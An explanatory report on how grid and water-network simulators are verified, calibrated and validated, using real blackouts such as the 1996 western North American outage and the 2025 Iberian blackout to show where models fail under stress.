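# Simulation evidence for infrastructure controllers in extreme conditions

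## What does an infrastructure simulator calculate, and what does it mean to validate one?

An infrastructure simulator is a computer model that calculates how an electricity grid or a water network responds to given conditions and actions. Engineers use simulators to decide where to build lines and pipes, and to predict how much power a transmission corridor can carry tomorrow or what would happen if a pump failed tonight. Researchers also increasingly use them to train and test learned controllers. A learned controller is control software whose rule for acting is fitted to data or simulated experience, whereas an ordinary controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote, such as "start the second pump when the tank falls below two metres".

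In training, the software receives the network's state from the simulator and uses a rule to choose an action. The simulator calculates the consequences, and the training procedure scores them and adjusts the rule to raise later scores. After enough rounds, the rule may run the simulated network very well. How well it will run the real network depends on how closely the simulation matches that network, including during rare emergencies.

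### What goes in and what comes out

A steady-state simulation of a grid calculates the power flows and voltages at which the network settles, but not how it reaches them. Power engineers call this a power-flow calculation. Its inputs are how the lines and transformers are connected, their electrical properties, the output of each power plant, and the demand at each substation.

In a simple example, three substations, A, B and C, are connected in a triangle by identical lines that can each carry 250 megawatts (MW). Power plants at A produce 300 MW, and a town at C consumes it. The power takes both routes from A to C at once, dividing between them in inverse proportion to their impedance, or opposition to the flow. The route through B is twice as long, so it has twice the impedance and carries half as much power. Ignoring losses, the direct line carries 200 MW and the route through B carries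 100 MW.

If the direct line fails, all 300 MW has to go through B, which is 50 MW more than those lines can carry. This is a contingency, the loss of one or more components whose effect engineers study in advance. A network is N-1 secure if it can lose any single component without breaching its operating limits, so this one fails the test. It would pass if the town's demand were 240 MW, at least as far as its lines are concerned. Grid operators run this test on thousands of components. European operators must repeat it at least every 15 minutes, according to *System State*, a glossary entry on the European rules. The result depends on which contingencies are on the list. Balu, Bertram and colleagues warn in *On-Line Power System Security Analysis* (1992) that "security" in this sense is a sometimes misleading label, because it means only surviving a preselected list of "credible" disturbances.

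What happens next to the overloaded lines depends on their protection settings, the thresholds at which devices automatically disconnect equipment to save it from damage. The power-flow equations do not include these settings. If the relay on the line from A to B acts at the current corresponding to 280 MW, it disconnects that line too, and the town loses power. This is a very short cascade, a sequence of outages in which earlier ones cause later ones. If the relay acts at 320 MW, the line stays in service and heats up, and the operators have some time to reduce the overload.

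A dynamic simulation calculates how a network's state changes over time after a disturbance. For power grids, the timescales of interest run from a few tens of milliseconds to many seconds, according to *Power System Model Validation* (2010) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. The simulation starts from a power-flow result and adds models of how power plants, their controls and customers' equipment respond.

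Suppose a grid at 50 hertz has 10,000 MW of spinning generators and suddenly loses another plant that was supplying 500 MW. The remaining machines make up the shortfall out of their own rotation, and so they slow down. If their rotation stores five seconds' worth of full output, the frequency starts to fall at

50 × 500 / (2 × 5 × 10,000) = 0.25 hertz per second.

With no further response, the frequency would reach 49 hertz after four seconds, and protection systems might by then be cutting off customers. In practice, devices called governors counter the fall by admitting more steam or water when a machine slows. The simulation produces a curve showing how far the frequency dips and when it recovers. The depth of the dip depends on how many plants respond and how quickly, which has to be determined empirically because it can't be derived from the laws of motion.

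The choice between the two kinds of simulation matters most when the grid is under strain. Engineers argued for years over whether static calculation could capture voltage collapse, a runaway fall in voltage across part of a grid. By 1992 Balu and colleagues had judged that static calculation could not fully explain it.

Water engineers also use a steady-state calculation, the hydraulic simulation of a pipe network. The best-known tool for it is EPANET, a free program from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The inputs are the length, diameter and roughness of each pipe, the height of each junction, the water levels in tanks, the characteristics of pumps and the demand at each point. The program finds the flows and pressures at which as much water leaves each junction as enters it and the pressure loss between any two points is the same along every route. To simulate a day, it calculates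 a series of these solutions, updating the tank levels between them. Sudden pressure waves, such as those caused by a valve slamming shut, require a dynamic simulation.

For example, suppose a reservoir 50 metres above a town supplies it through one long pipe. Engineers measure pressure as the height of water it could support. At ordinary demand, friction uses up 10 metres, which leaves 40 at the taps. Friction loss grows roughly with the square of the flow, so if demand doubles, the loss is 40 metres and the taps have 10. If demand triples, the loss is 90 metres and the calculated pressure is minus 40, which is impossible because a perfect vacuum is only about 10 metres below atmospheric pressure. The error comes from assuming that people keep drawing triple the normal flow whatever the pressure, not from the friction law. In reality the taps would run dry. Some simulators let demand fall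 with pressure, but someone has to supply the curve relating the two.

### Verification, calibration and validation

"Checking the model" can mean verification, calibration or validation. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines verification as finding out how accurately a program solves its own equations. Calibration means using measurements to infer the parameters that theory does not supply. Validation means finding out how well the model represents the real world for its intended uses.

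In the reservoir example, an engineer verifies the program by working out the 10-metre loss by hand and comparing it with the program's result. Nobody knows how rough a pipe is after forty years underground, so the engineer calibrates the model by adjusting the roughness until the calculated pressures match the gauges. To validate the result, the engineer predicts the pressures for a different day, compares them with that day's readings, and judges whether the difference is small enough for the job. An error of three metres may be harmless in planning a housing estate but serious in deciding whether a fire hose will work at the top of the hill. Accuracy can also differ between outputs in the same run, so a grid model might be accurate for frequency but not for local voltage. This is why the National Research Council committee regards simply calling a model valid as almost always meaningless.

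The committee also sets out a standard way of writing down the problem:

measurement = *f*(*x*, *θ*) + *δ*(*x*) + noise.

Here *f* is the simulator, *x* stands for the conditions one can observe or set, such as demand and tank levels, and *θ* stands for the parameters one has to fit, such as roughness. The model error, *δ*, is the difference between the simulator and the real system, and running the simulator more often does not change it. Because *δ* depends on *x*, the error measured on ordinary days may differ from the error in extreme conditions.

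Calibration can also hide model error. Suppose a crew left a valve half shut years ago and nobody recorded it. An engineer who fits the pipe roughness will get a value that is too high. The modelled pressures will closely match the measured ones, but the model's predictions will be wrong once someone opens the valve. In the committee's terms, the fitted parameters and the model error are confounded, meaning that a wrong parameter value can compensate for an error in the model.

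Validating a model of a whole grid takes much more work. In the procedure NERC described in 2010, engineers pick a real disturbance and reconstruct the state of the grid just before it: which lines were in service, what each plant was producing, how transformers were set, and how much power customers were using. They then simulate the disturbance and compare the result with recordings of frequency, voltage and power from around the network. Where the two differ, they look for the component responsible. They know the parameters of generators fairly well but those of customer load much less well, so they tune the model to fit the recordings. There is no fixed pass mark, and NERC describes the decision as a matter of engineering judgement. At the time, the industry regularly validated individual components such as power plants, but did not usually validate models of entire interconnections systematically.

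Some of what engineers call validation is therefore calibration. If they tuned a model to match a disturbance, that match is weak evidence that the model will predict the next one correctly. NERC advised looking for the best match across several system conditions, which helps, provided the conditions really differ.

### How far a validation reaches

A simulator's validated range is the set of conditions in which engineers have compared it with measurements and found it accurate enough. The National Research Council committee uses the term "domain of applicability" and illustrates it with balls dropped from a tower 60 metres high. A calibrated model that includes gravity but not air predicts the fall of a bowling ball well, but it fails for a basketball and a baseball, which the air slows noticeably. Adding a correction based on each ball's size and density improves the predictions a great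 deal, but in the corrected model a ball still never reaches terminal velocity, the constant speed a real ball settles to if it falls for long enough. The 60-metre drops would not reveal this error. The general danger is that physics with little effect in the tests may have a large effect in the new conditions.

It takes judgement to decide whether the better model, which includes air resistance, can be trusted for a softball dropped from 100 metres. A cautious reader would trust it only for the three balls tested and for heights between 10 and 60 metres. A more generous reader would accept any ball whose size and density fall between those of the three. The committee gives no formula for choosing between these ranges because none exists.

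The problem is worse for a large power grid, which has thousands of lines, plants and loads. With so many dimensions, virtually every new case lies outside the region that past measurements enclose. This includes an ordinary day with slightly different demand, which probably involves no new phenomenon. Engineers therefore cannot use that region to decide whether a simulator is within its range. They have to ask whether the new case introduces a new phenomenon, such as air-conditioner motors stalling because the voltage is too low.

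### The operating states

Power engineers have long divided grid operation into states. Dy Liacco (1967), in *The Adaptive Reliability Control System*, used three. In the preventive state, all customers have power and the aim is to keep it that way at the lowest cost. In the emergency state, the system is in distress and cost becomes secondary. In the restorative state, some customers have lost power and the aim is to restore it quickly and safely. Fink and Carlsen (1978), in *Power/energy*, an article on operating "under stress and strain", set control objectives for different levels and types of emergency. Engineers now associate them with a five-state scheme.

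| State | Customers supplied | Network within its limits | Aim of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All | Yes, and still so after a credible loss | Run cheaply and stay secure |
| Alert | All | Yes, but one more loss could end that | Regain the margin |
| Emergency | All | No | Relieve the strain before equipment trips |
| In extremis | Not all | No, and the network is breaking up | Save as much of it as possible |
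| Restorative | Not all | Yes, in the parts still running | Reconnect everyone |

The European rules use a similar scheme. In *System State*, the normal state is N-1 secure, the alert state is within limits but not N-1 secure, and the emergency state is outside those limits. The European Commission's *Network code on electricity emergency and restoration* (2017) adds a blackout state and a restoration state.

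"Extreme conditions" here means the emergency, in extremis and restorative states, whatever the weather. A hurricane is not extreme in this sense if every line stays within its limits. Cascading failures count even in mild weather, as does a black start, which is the first step of restoration after a blackout and involves restarting a power plant without supply from the grid. The states also apply fairly well to water systems. Pressure below the required minimum is an emergency, the loss of whole districts corresponds to breakup, and refilling empty mains is restoration.

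This report defines extreme conditions by the system's states, because limits and lost supply can be observed without knowing anything about simulators. The claim that simulators lack validation in extreme conditions could therefore turn out to be false. Calling conditions extreme when nobody has validated a simulator in them would be simpler, but it would make the claim true by definition, and no evidence could count for or against it.

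### The claim and the opposing view

This report examines a claim with two parts, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that grid and water simulators have been validated least in extreme conditions. The second is that a controller's mistakes do the most harm in those conditions.

*Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (Bialek et al., 2016), a review by an IEEE working group, found some consensus on how much detail a power-flow study or a standard contingency analysis needs, but none yet for simulations of cascading failures. Each mechanism added to a cascade model requires assumptions about how the system behaves in conditions that engineers rarely observe. Using a "digital twin", a simulator that is continuously updated with live measurements from its physical counterpart, may not solve this problem. *Foundational Research Gaps and Future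 Directions for Digital Twins* (National Academies, 2024) notes that the counterpart can still enter states far from those its builders envisaged.

The second part is about the harm each mistake does, not the total. A controller that wastes a little fuel every hour of the year may well run up a large bill. But a wrong action in the normal state usually leaves time to correct it, whereas one in an emergency can turn an overload into a blackout, and a few large blackouts do much of the harm. Dy Liacco observed that correct decisions matter more when someone must act at once, but his conclusion is in tension with the claim. He thought emergencies practically ruled out manual control because they demand both speed and correctness, and he wanted more automation in them.

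The opposing view is that simulators can be useful in extreme conditions because the physical laws stay the same. Current divides between two lines by the same law in a blackout as in normal operation, and water follows the same laws in a drought. The National Research Council committee warns about extrapolation, but holds that models with this kind of physical basis often support useful predictions in untested conditions. A simulator is also the only safe place to rehearse a disaster, since no one will black out a city to test a restoration plan. The European Commission's code accordingly includes requirements for simulations and tests of restoration. An operator who distrusts the simulator has to rely on experience, which is just as scarce for rare events. The committee criticises the demand that a model be proven before anyone uses it, because this can lead to inaction when action is needed.

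All of that seems right to me-free inspection of the equations, but a simulator contains more than physical laws.

The points about physics and rehearsal are sound, but a simulator contains more than physical laws. It also contains relay settings, governor responses and guesses about what customers do when voltage or water pressure drops. The disagreement is about how much of the simulated result in an emergency comes from the laws and how much from these other inputs. In the triangle of substations, physical law determines how the 300 MW flows once the direct line is gone. Whether the simulator correctly predicts if the town keeps its supply depends on whether its relay setting, 280 or 320, matches the one on the real line.

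## How well have grid simulations matched real disturbances?

In the triangle of substations, someone could inspect the relay to see whether it acts at 280 MW or 320 MW. On a real grid, engineers usually make this check after a disturbance, by replaying the event in the simulator and comparing the result with the recordings.

A match between a simulation and a real disturbance is weaker evidence if engineers fitted the model to the recordings afterwards. Replaying the event with the model as it stood the day before tests what planners were relying on. The strictest test would be a forecast written down beforehand, but such forecasts are rare because nobody knows which combination of outages to simulate. A replay is easier, even with an unaltered model, because the engineers supply the outages and the simulator only has to calculate how the rest of the grid responds.

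### Western North America, August 1996

Engineers have published two simulated replays of one large blackout, one with the old model and one with a fitted model. On 10 August 1996 the Pacific Northwest was sending large amounts of power south to California over the alternating-current lines of the California-Oregon Intertie and a long direct-current line, the Pacific HVDC Intertie. At 15:42 a 500-kilovolt (kV) line carrying 1,300 MW sagged too close to a tree and flashed over. Its power moved onto neighbouring lines, loading some of them to 115% of their thermal rating, and voltages along the lower Columbia River fell.

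About five minutes later, a relay failure disconnected one of the smaller lines and another sagged into a tree. Thirteen generators at the McNary power station began to trip one after another because their protection malfunctioned. Power began swinging back and forth across the western grid roughly every four seconds. The swings grew, and 75 seconds after the McNary trips began, the California-Oregon Intertie opened. The grid broke into four islands and 7.49 million customers lost power.

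Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, first replayed these events with the standard database of the Western Systems Coordinating Council, which coordinated the western grid. Utilities had supplied the data, and engineers used the models for planning and operational studies. The simulated grid stayed stable and its swings died away, whereas the real swings grew until the grid split. In the simulation, voltages did not decline and the direct-current line carried steady power, although power on the real line had swung too. After the McNary trips, the simulated frequency dip was only 60% of the recorded one.

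Simulating this exact sequence in advance with the standard database would have shown the grid surviving it. A controller trained on the same database would not have learned that the southward transfers needed to be cut.

Kosterev and colleagues then made five changes to the model, starting with the direct-current line. The standard model gave it two terminals and very simple controls, while the real line has four terminals and several layers of control. As the alternating voltage at the northern end swung, the older converters there reached their limits at the bottom of each swing and lost control of the current, then regained it at the top. This made the line's power swing too, which worsened the disturbance. A detailed model from the engineers' employer, the federal Bonneville Power Administration, reproduced this behaviour.

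The second change added automatic generation control, a central system that raises the output of selected plants to restore frequency and scheduled exchanges. Dynamic simulations typically leave it out. In 1996 it raised output mainly at plants on the upper Columbia, which pushed more power through already strained lines.

For the third change, the engineers switched off the simulated governors on large steam turbines. In the database, these plants raised their output as soon as the frequency dropped, but the extra steam can take minutes to arrive, depending on how a plant runs its boiler. With the governors off, the simulated frequency closely followed the recording. The assumption of an immediate response accounts for most of the missing 40% of the dip.

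The fourth change concerned reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing any net work. Supplying it raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. During the five minutes of low voltage, an automatic system at several hydroelectric plants was reducing the generators' reactive output to keep it within their capability. Two gas-fired plants were holding a fixed ratio of reactive to active power, so they gave limited voltage support, and an operator at another plant had turned the reactive output down. Once the model included all this, its voltages in the lower Columbia area matched the recorded ones.

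The simulated grid was still too stable, so the engineers then changed the customer loads. In the database, loads in the Northwest and Canada drew a constant current, so their power fell when the voltage fell, which relieved the grid. But much of the demand that Saturday came from air conditioners in the cities and irrigation in the countryside. When the engineers substituted a mixture of induction motors and simpler loads, the simulated swings began to grow like the real ones.

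To compare the swings, they used damping, which measures how fast an oscillation dies away. With positive damping each swing is smaller than the last, and with zero damping the swings continue unchanged. Negative damping means that the grid and its controls are feeding energy into the oscillation, so each swing is bigger than the last. If the percentages in the study are damping ratios, the usual convention, a ratio *ζ* multiplies the size of the swings in each cycle by

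exp(−2π*ζ* / √(1 − *ζ*²)).

For the recorded value just before the breakup, −7.62%, this is about 1.6.

| Stage | Recorded | Re-simulated | Growth per cycle, recorded and re-simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swings begin | 0.266 hertz, 0% | 0.247 hertz, 0% | None in either |
| After plants raise output | 0.242 hertz, −2.66% | 0.237 hertz, −2.62% | 1.18 and 1.18 times |
| Just before breakup | 0.217 hertz, −7.62% | 0.208 hertz, −6.35% | 1.6 and 1.5 times |

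The simulation closely matches the real disturbance but is still slightly optimistic about damping. Small damping errors compound, so at the final rates, twelve seconds of swinging would enlarge the real oscillation about 3.5 times and the simulated one about 2.7 times.

The result seems to be more than curve-fitting. Four of the five changes describe equipment and practices that an engineer could confirm without data from the blackout, such as the direct-current line's four terminals. The fitted model also had to reproduce several things at once, including the changing frequency of the swings, their timing in different parts of the grid, and the average voltages and flows. An adjustment that matched one of these by luck would probably have made another less accurate.

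The load model is weaker evidence because the engineers chose it last, after seeing the remaining error, and many mixtures of motors and other loads might have given similar damping. The study does not report testing the finished model on a second disturbance. Western utilities still adopted the changes on an interim basis in their studies of how much power the grid could safely transfer, which was surely better than continuing to use a database that had just failed to reproduce a blackout.

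The replay also ends when the intertie opens, and Kosterev and colleagues did not study the cascade that followed. The good match therefore covers the emergency state, but the breakup into islands remains untested.

### Solar, wind and battery plants in North America

Engineers could at least make their model fit the 1996 disturbance. NERC has reported a worse result for inverter-based resources, which are solar, wind and battery plants that connect to the grid through power electronics. When a short circuit makes the voltage dip for a tenth of a second, a plant's software and protection settings determine its response, which can include cutting its output or disconnecting.

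On 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas, and caused a short circuit, which protection cleared within a few cycles, as it should. Solar plants elsewhere in the region dropped about 1,100 MW, although the fault had disconnected none of them. NERC and its Texas counterpart found several causes at different plants. Some inverters had lost track of the grid's phase angle and tripped, and others had tripped on a brief overvoltage. A standard contingency study of that fault would have removed the faulted generator and assumed that the distant solar plants stayed connected.

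NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), a formal alert to grid companies and plant owners, reports that major events since 2016 have involved more than 15,000 MW of unexpected generation loss. Planning studies had not predicted these events, and NERC's own studies could not replicate how the grid and the plants had behaved. The failure to predict might only mean that nobody had put the right fault on the list, but engineers knew the fault when they tried to replicate the events, and their models still did not reproduce the response.

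A month earlier, NERC (2025) had published an analysis of plant data that partly explains this. It counted ten large disturbances totaling slightly under 15,000 MW, about 10,000 MW of it between 2020 and 2024. It then compared the field settings that owners reported for 150 plants with the settings in the simulation models.

The comparison covered how plants respond to changes in frequency. The field setting for whether this response was switched on matched the model of the whole interconnection for 87% of plants. Agreement was lower on the three settings that determine the response: 30% for how strongly a plant should cut its output when the frequency is high, 46% for how strongly it should raise output when the frequency is low, and 35% for how far the frequency must fall before the plant reacts. The owners' own model files did little better, at around 40% on each of the three. So for most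 of these plants, the settings in the grid-wide model did not match the owner's description of the equipment.

In some cases the reported field setting may be wrong and the model right, because many owners did not have the information and relied on manufacturers or consultants for it. The figures also cover settings that govern a plant's response to frequency, whereas protection tripping caused much of the lost output at Odessa. NERC also examined protection settings and found that about two-thirds of those reported did not use the inverters' full ability to stay connected. A model that assumes plants will stay connected for as long as their hardware allows would therefore be too optimistic.

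The ten events show that modelling errors recur and can involve a lot of generation at once, about 1,500 MW per event on average. This matters to a grid operator that holds reserves against the loss of one big power station. The events don't give an error rate, because NERC picked them for being large and involving widespread, unexpected losses. The count leaves out faults during which solar plants behaved as modelled, and there could be very many of those.

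### Iberia, April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power on 28 April 2025. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that 55 million people were affected and that the direct cause was overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability, which engineers commonly study separately. A 49-member expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, investigated the blackout for ten months. The panel concluded that many factors combined, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), which calls the event the first of its kind. The blackout spread through high voltage, whereas earlier European blackouts had typically spread as overloaded lines tripped.

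The cascade depended on how Spanish solar and wind plants handled reactive power. Most ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in a constant ratio to their active power regardless of voltage. They were absorbing reactive power, which held the voltage down. When such a plant reduces its output, it absorbs less reactive power and the voltage rises. Albustami and Taha (2026) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that at a power factor of 0.98 the ratio is about 0.2, so a 500 MW fall in output removes about 100 megavars (MVAr, the unit of reactive power) of absorption.

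Something very similar to this happened in the last minute. The table combines their chronology, which follows the panel's final report, with the panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants at fixed power factor reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, removing 355 MW of generation and 165 MVAr of absorption |
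| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW trips across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

Each plant that tripped stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at other plants and tripped some of them. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when frequency falls, could not stop this because voltage tends to rise further when a grid carries less load. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) suggests that the load shedding may even have made the overvoltage worse. The sequence from the Granada trip to separation took 24 seconds.

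The most important detail for simulation is the voltage near Granada just before the first trip, which Albustami and Taha give as 417.9 kV on the 400 kV grid. That was below Spain's limit of 435 kV and even Portugal's stricter limit of 420 kV. A conventional check of transmission voltages would have found nothing wrong, yet overvoltage protection disconnected the plants.

The explanation is that many plants connect to the 400 kV grid through transformers, and their protective relays measure the voltage on the lower-voltage side. Suppose a transformer's ratio is set during a period of low voltage, so that 390 kV on the grid gives 226 kV on a plant's 220 kV network. If the grid then rises to 418 kV before the ratio changes, the plant's side rises in proportion, to 226 × 418 / 390 = 242 kV. That is 10% above nominal, and a relay set at that level disconnects the plant. Transformers can adjust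 their ratio, but usually after a deliberate delay, which Albustami and Taha put at 30 to 120 seconds per step. EPRI found voltage changes of more than 15 kV in 30 seconds that morning, probably too fast for the transformers to follow.

According to ENTSO-E, the panel found that many protection settings differed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the system's needs. The problem lay largely in overvoltage protection on the plants' transformers, on the local networks that collect power from several plants, and on equipment further downstream. Some of these relays belonged to third parties. The problem affected hundreds of megawatts of plant and was complicated because the relays measured different voltages from those the grid operator monitored.

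EPRI notes that the investigation reports it reviewed, which predate the panel's final report, did not document which analysis tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. The operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), partly fills this gap in its own account. Its daily calculations assumed that every plant would meet its voltage control obligations, and on that basis it considered the scheduled plants sufficient.

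The assumption proved wrong, or at least too generous. Albustami and Taha, citing the final report, write that several conventional generators met their reactive-power reference in less than the required 75% of samples that morning, though the panel did not find them in breach. The rules also did not specify how fast a generator had to respond, so one could comply and still do little in the seconds that mattered.

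The parties disagree about blame, and both have an obvious interest in where it falls. Red Eléctrica stresses that certain plants failed to provide the dynamic control that regulations required. EPRI, whose review the generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, stresses that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled that day was the lowest of 2025. Who is right hardly matters for judging the simulator, because on either account the grid had less working voltage control than a calculation based on the rules would show.

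This blackout is harder to replay than the 1996 one because the record is incomplete. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the panel's caveats that owners of some plants that tripped had no fault recordings, that not all data had time stamps accurate enough to establish the order of events, and that the list of trips may be incomplete. An engineer who replays the cascade must therefore guess some of the outages. If the simulated voltage comes out too low, the engineer can raise it by assuming one more trip. A good match would therefore be easier to get and would be weaker evidence that the simulation is accurate.

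Albustami and Taha have reproduced the mechanism on a 2,000-node test system. They developed a fast method for finding events likely to set off a chain of overvoltage trips, and it identified the event that starts the simulated cascade. In their tests, it also flagged every event that caused a secondary trip within the time it examined. But they checked the method against a slower, more detailed simulation, so the results show that two calculations agree and that the explanation is internally consistent. It is still unknown whether the method would have flagged the Granada event at 12:32 with the data the control room had.

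A simulator may be good enough to answer some questions about the blackout even if it can't reproduce every trip. One such question is whether the cause was low inertia, a shortage of heavy spinning machines that slow changes in frequency, as commentators soon claimed. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* reports that the panel's analysis indicated much higher inertia would still not have prevented the loss of synchronism. Nobody can rerun the day with more turbines, so this conclusion has to come from some kind of model. It seems fairly safe, because voltage was driving the trips and the result doesn't depend on exactly when one plant disconnected. Red Eléctrica also ruled out inertia as the cause.

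### The case for the models

The five changes in the 1996 study all corrected errors in the controls, the loads or the direct-current link. They did not change the equations for how power divides among the alternating-current lines. Well-known relations also explain why the voltage rose in Iberia when plants stopped absorbing reactive power. As defenders of simulation would expect, the physical laws held, and the faulty inputs were things that people can measure and correct.

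On 8 September 2011 a blackout spread across parts of Arizona, southern California and Baja California. A joint inquiry by NERC and the federal energy regulator found that its simulations, which did not need such extensive repairs, agreed very well with the recorded event until a protection scheme separated the grid near the San Onofre nuclear plant. This is strong evidence for the models, because the grid was already in serious trouble by then. The models did not reproduce the tripping of the plant's units or the collapse of the San Diego area that followed, because they left out some of the equipment involved. These failures came as the grid broke up, the same stage that the 1996 study left out.

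Smaller disturbances are a fairer source of evidence than famous blackouts, which researchers study partly because they were surprising. Smaller disturbances happen often and usually leave the recordings intact, so an engineer can tune a model on one and test it on the next. This is usually as close to real prediction as the field gets. Passing several such tests is good reason to trust a model for disturbances of that size, and most disturbances on a grid in a year are no bigger.

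A model can replay many moderate disturbances successfully and still contain a serious error that only a large one exposes. In 1996, the real direct-current line at first held its power constant, as the crude standard model predicted. The two diverged only when falling voltage drove the converters to their limits. The model was adequate on this point for disturbances too mild to reach those limits, so validating it against them would not have revealed the error. Similarly, an overvoltage relay has no effect on the grid until the voltage reaches its threshold.

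The choice of validation cases can add to the problem. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post, reproduces the panel's comparison of the events of 28 April 2025 with the official European incident scale. Spanish voltage exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, but it had to do so for more than 30 seconds to count as a voltage incident. The oscillations earlier that morning met none of the criteria either. Engineers who chose their cases from the official list of incidents would have skipped a similar morning that ended without a blackout, though it would have been a very good test of a voltage model.

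Weather is a poor guide to where the models are weak. *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain, Portugal blackout* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2026) reports that the panel described 28 April 2025 as a typical spring day, mild and mostly sunny. The Odessa disturbance began with a failed component at a power station, and the 1996 disturbance began on a summer afternoon with a fault between a heavily loaded line and a tree. A utility that tested its simulator only against hurricanes and ice storms would have missed all three. Each disturbance was big enough, or fast enough, to activate limits and protection settings that were wrong in the models or missing from them.

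## Why do models err more when the system is under stress?

Ordinary operation gives engineers very little information about the limits and protection settings that mattered in these disturbances. A small example shows how little.

### Dormant terms

Suppose an output *y* depends on a load *x* in this way:

*y* = 2*x*, for *x* up to 100

*y* = 2*x* + *b*(*x* − 100), for *x* above 100.

An engineer has many readings, all taken at loads of 90 or less. The term containing *b* is zero in that range, so the data fit *b* = 0 and *b* = 10 equally well. At *x* = 120, the model predicts 240 if *b* = 0 and 440 if *b* = 10. Another million readings below 100 would fix the slope of 2 to many decimal places but wouldn't help estimate *b*. Leaving the term out of the model has the same problem, because it assumes *b* = 0.

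On an ordinary day, a generator adjusts its reactive power to hold the voltage steady, and it looks like a perfect regulator. But too much current would overheat its windings, so a limiter stops the adjustment when the current reaches a set limit. The voltage then drifts as if there were no regulator. Recordings from days when the generator stayed below its limit can't show where that limit is.

In a more recent case, on 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in the eastern United States led data centres to drop about 1,500 MW of demand at once. ReliabilityFirst's *Incident review and guidance on voltage sensitive large loads* (2025) reports that nobody had anticipated the loss, and that the grid had not historically lost so much load at once in response to a fault. According to NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*, the sites had switched to backup power systems,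 which take over when the grid voltage is disturbed.

Bauer (2025), a NERC engineer, calls the data centres' protection philosophy "3 strikes you're out". The equipment tolerates two voltage dips but disconnects from the grid at the third. Many power lines reconnect automatically after a fault, and if the fault is still there, each attempt causes another dip. An engineer could collect hundreds of recordings of data centres staying connected through single dips and have no evidence that the equipment counts them.

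The owners could have told anyone who asked, so a term that doesn't show up in operating data may still be easy to find in a manual. But asking every owner takes a long time. Bauer (2025), in slides for a Texas task force eight months after the event, still listed understanding this response at every facility as a need. PJM, the grid operator for the region where the event happened, recorded another loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and has recorded a larger one since.

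### Small errors near a threshold

A model with the right threshold can still go wrong if it calculates the flow slightly inaccurately. In the triangle of substations, suppose the relay trips the line at 280 MW, the real flow is 282 MW, and the simulator is 1% low at 279 MW. The real line trips and the town loses power, while the simulated town keeps its supply. After that, the simulation diverges further and further from the real system.

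A 1% error in a simulated flow is usually harmless on an ordinary day because flows are far below the relay settings. Suppose the simulator's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2% of the setting. For a line loaded to 70% of its setting, a false trip would require an error of fifteen standard deviations, which practically never happens. For a line loaded to 98%, an error of one standard deviation is enough, so the simulator trips the line wrongly about 16% of the time. With ten such lines and independent errors, the chance of getting all ten right is only about 18%. The simulator therefore gets more outcomes wrong under stress, even though its flow calculations are as accurate as before, because flows are closer to the relay settings.

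The European power grid split at a threshold of this kind on 4 November 2006. The German operator E.ON Netz had switched off an extra-high-voltage line so that a cruise ship could pass safely, according to the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. This left a very high flow on the line between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf, which connected E.ON's grid to neighbouring RWE's. The protection devices at the line's two ends had different settings. The *Interim Report* (2006) by UCTE, the association of European grid operators, calls this information critical, and Bialek (2024) notes that E.ON's dispatchers did not have it.

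At 22:07 an alarm went off, and the dispatchers connected two busbars in a substation, expecting to reduce the current on a line by 80 amperes. The current rose instead. The line disconnected automatically, and others followed from north to south. The European regulators' group ERGEG describes in its final report how the grid split into three areas, each with a large imbalance between generation and demand.

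The dispatchers had made their estimate without a simulation, so this wasn't a model failure. It is partly evidence for using models, since a later analysis showed that the grid had not been N-1 secure after the first line was switched out, and a power-flow program would probably have shown that connecting the busbars would raise the current. Its prediction of whether the line would trip would then have depended on the trip settings it used. With only the higher of the two settings, it would have kept the line in service at flows where the real line trips.

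Better modelling can't remove this sensitivity. Bialek and colleagues point out that two similar tools with similar data may give different results for whether a line trips, and that even the real grid may behave differently on successive days under very similar conditions. So a simulator may get a particular sequence of trips wrong and still be about as good as a simulator can be.

### Outages with a common cause

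A cold front reaches every power plant in a region within a day or two, and a flood can submerge every transformer in a substation. Studies often assume that equipment failures are independent, which can greatly change their results.

If ten identical plants are each out of action 5% of the time and fail independently, the chance that five or more are out at once is about 1 in 16,000. Suppose instead that 2% of hours are severely cold, and that each plant has a 50% chance of being out in those hours and about a 4.1% chance in all others. Each plant is still out 5% of the time overall, but the chance that five or more are out at once is now about 1 in 80, roughly two hundred times higher. An engineer who checks only each plant's average outage rate will therefore not notice that a model wrongly assumes independent failures.

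Murphy, Sowell and Apt write that most methods for judging whether a grid has enough generation wrongly assume that failures are independent and occur at fixed rates. Carnegie Mellon University describes research using 25 years of outage data from PJM, in which failure rates depended on temperature. It cites the extreme cold of early 2014 as evidence that failures are correlated, and warns that assuming independence can understate how much capacity the grid needs. This error can be corrected because temperature is easy to measure and the records already exist.

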